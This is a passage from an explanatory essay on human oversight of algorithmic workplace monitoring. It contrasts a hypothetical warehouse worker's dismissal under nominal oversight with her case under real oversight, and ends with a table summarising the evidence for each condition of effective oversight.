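In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker called Marta is on a final written warning. One day the system records 36 idle minutes, six more than the limit, and recommends dismissal. Marta lost 18 of those minutes to a broken label printer, spent nine helping a new colleague restack a fallen pallet, and spent the other nine chatting.

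With nominal oversight, the supervisor receives the total a week later, along with 24 other flags to close before the end of the shift. Company policy allows supervisors to override any recommendation, but in practice they must write a case for human resources, and a monthly report counts every override as an "exception". The supervisor asks Marta what happened last Tuesday. She says a printer broke but can't remember when, and the supervisor can't see the maintenance records. The supervisor writes "explanation considered, not substantiated" and confirms the dismissal. Human resources checks that the form is complete and signs it. The works council saw a presentation about the system two years ago but never hears about Marta's case.

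The company's file now shows a trained supervisor with authority to override, a conversation with the worker, a written reason and two signatures, but not that Marta was idle for only nine minutes.

With real oversight, the supervisor receives a list of the gaps the same afternoon, with times and places but no recommended penalty, and has 20 minutes scheduled for the inquiry. Marta remembers the printer and the pallet. The fault appears in the maintenance log, and the new colleague confirms the rest. The supervisor removes 27 minutes, records a reason for each change, and leaves the nine minutes of chatting on the record. Removing the 27 minutes cancels the recommendation, and the supervisor needs nobody else's permission to do it.

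On Friday an engineer and a member of the works council go through the week's corrections. They find six more flags from station 14, cancel them and stop the system from flagging anyone there until the printer works. They also check Marta's earlier warnings and discover that the same printer caused one of them, so they withdraw it.

Removing one condition could change the result. Without the maintenance log, the supervisor would have only Marta's account of half of the 36 minutes. If the company counted overrides against supervisors, the supervisor might believe Marta and still confirm the dismissal. Without the Friday meeting, Marta would keep her job, but the next worker at station 14 would face the same problem.

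If Marta had spent all 36 minutes in the break room, a careful supervisor might have confirmed the recommendation, and the oversight would still have been real. But neither supervisor could decide whether anyone should lose their job over 30 idle minutes. Only management could change that rule, either in negotiation with workers' representatives or to comply with a legal limit.

### How strong is the evidence?

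| Condition | Main evidence | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override without permission | Plainly necessary, but Polish job-centre advisers rarely used it and most American judges used it badly | How much it helps when the other conditions are weak |
| Access to data and reasons | Court and regulatory cases in which nobody contacted the worker; experiments with doctors | Whether overseers can check complex scores that nobody can explain |
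| Enough time per case | Caseload arithmetic; mixed results from experiments | Whether supervisors would use extra time to investigate |
| Protection from reprisal | Interviews in Polish job centres and Amazon warehouses | How many more errors protected overseers would correct |
| Targets that don't punish corrections | Australia's Robodebt scheme; field data on pricing at Zara | Whether better targets would reduce unfair penalties |
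| A route from corrections to system changes | The Las Vegas housekeepers; an experiment with packers at Alibaba | Whether companies respond when no union presses them and the change doesn't raise output |
| Worker representation | Case studies from Germany, Norway, Canada and elsewhere | Whether it reduces unfair penalties, and how much is due to the kind of company that has strong unions |
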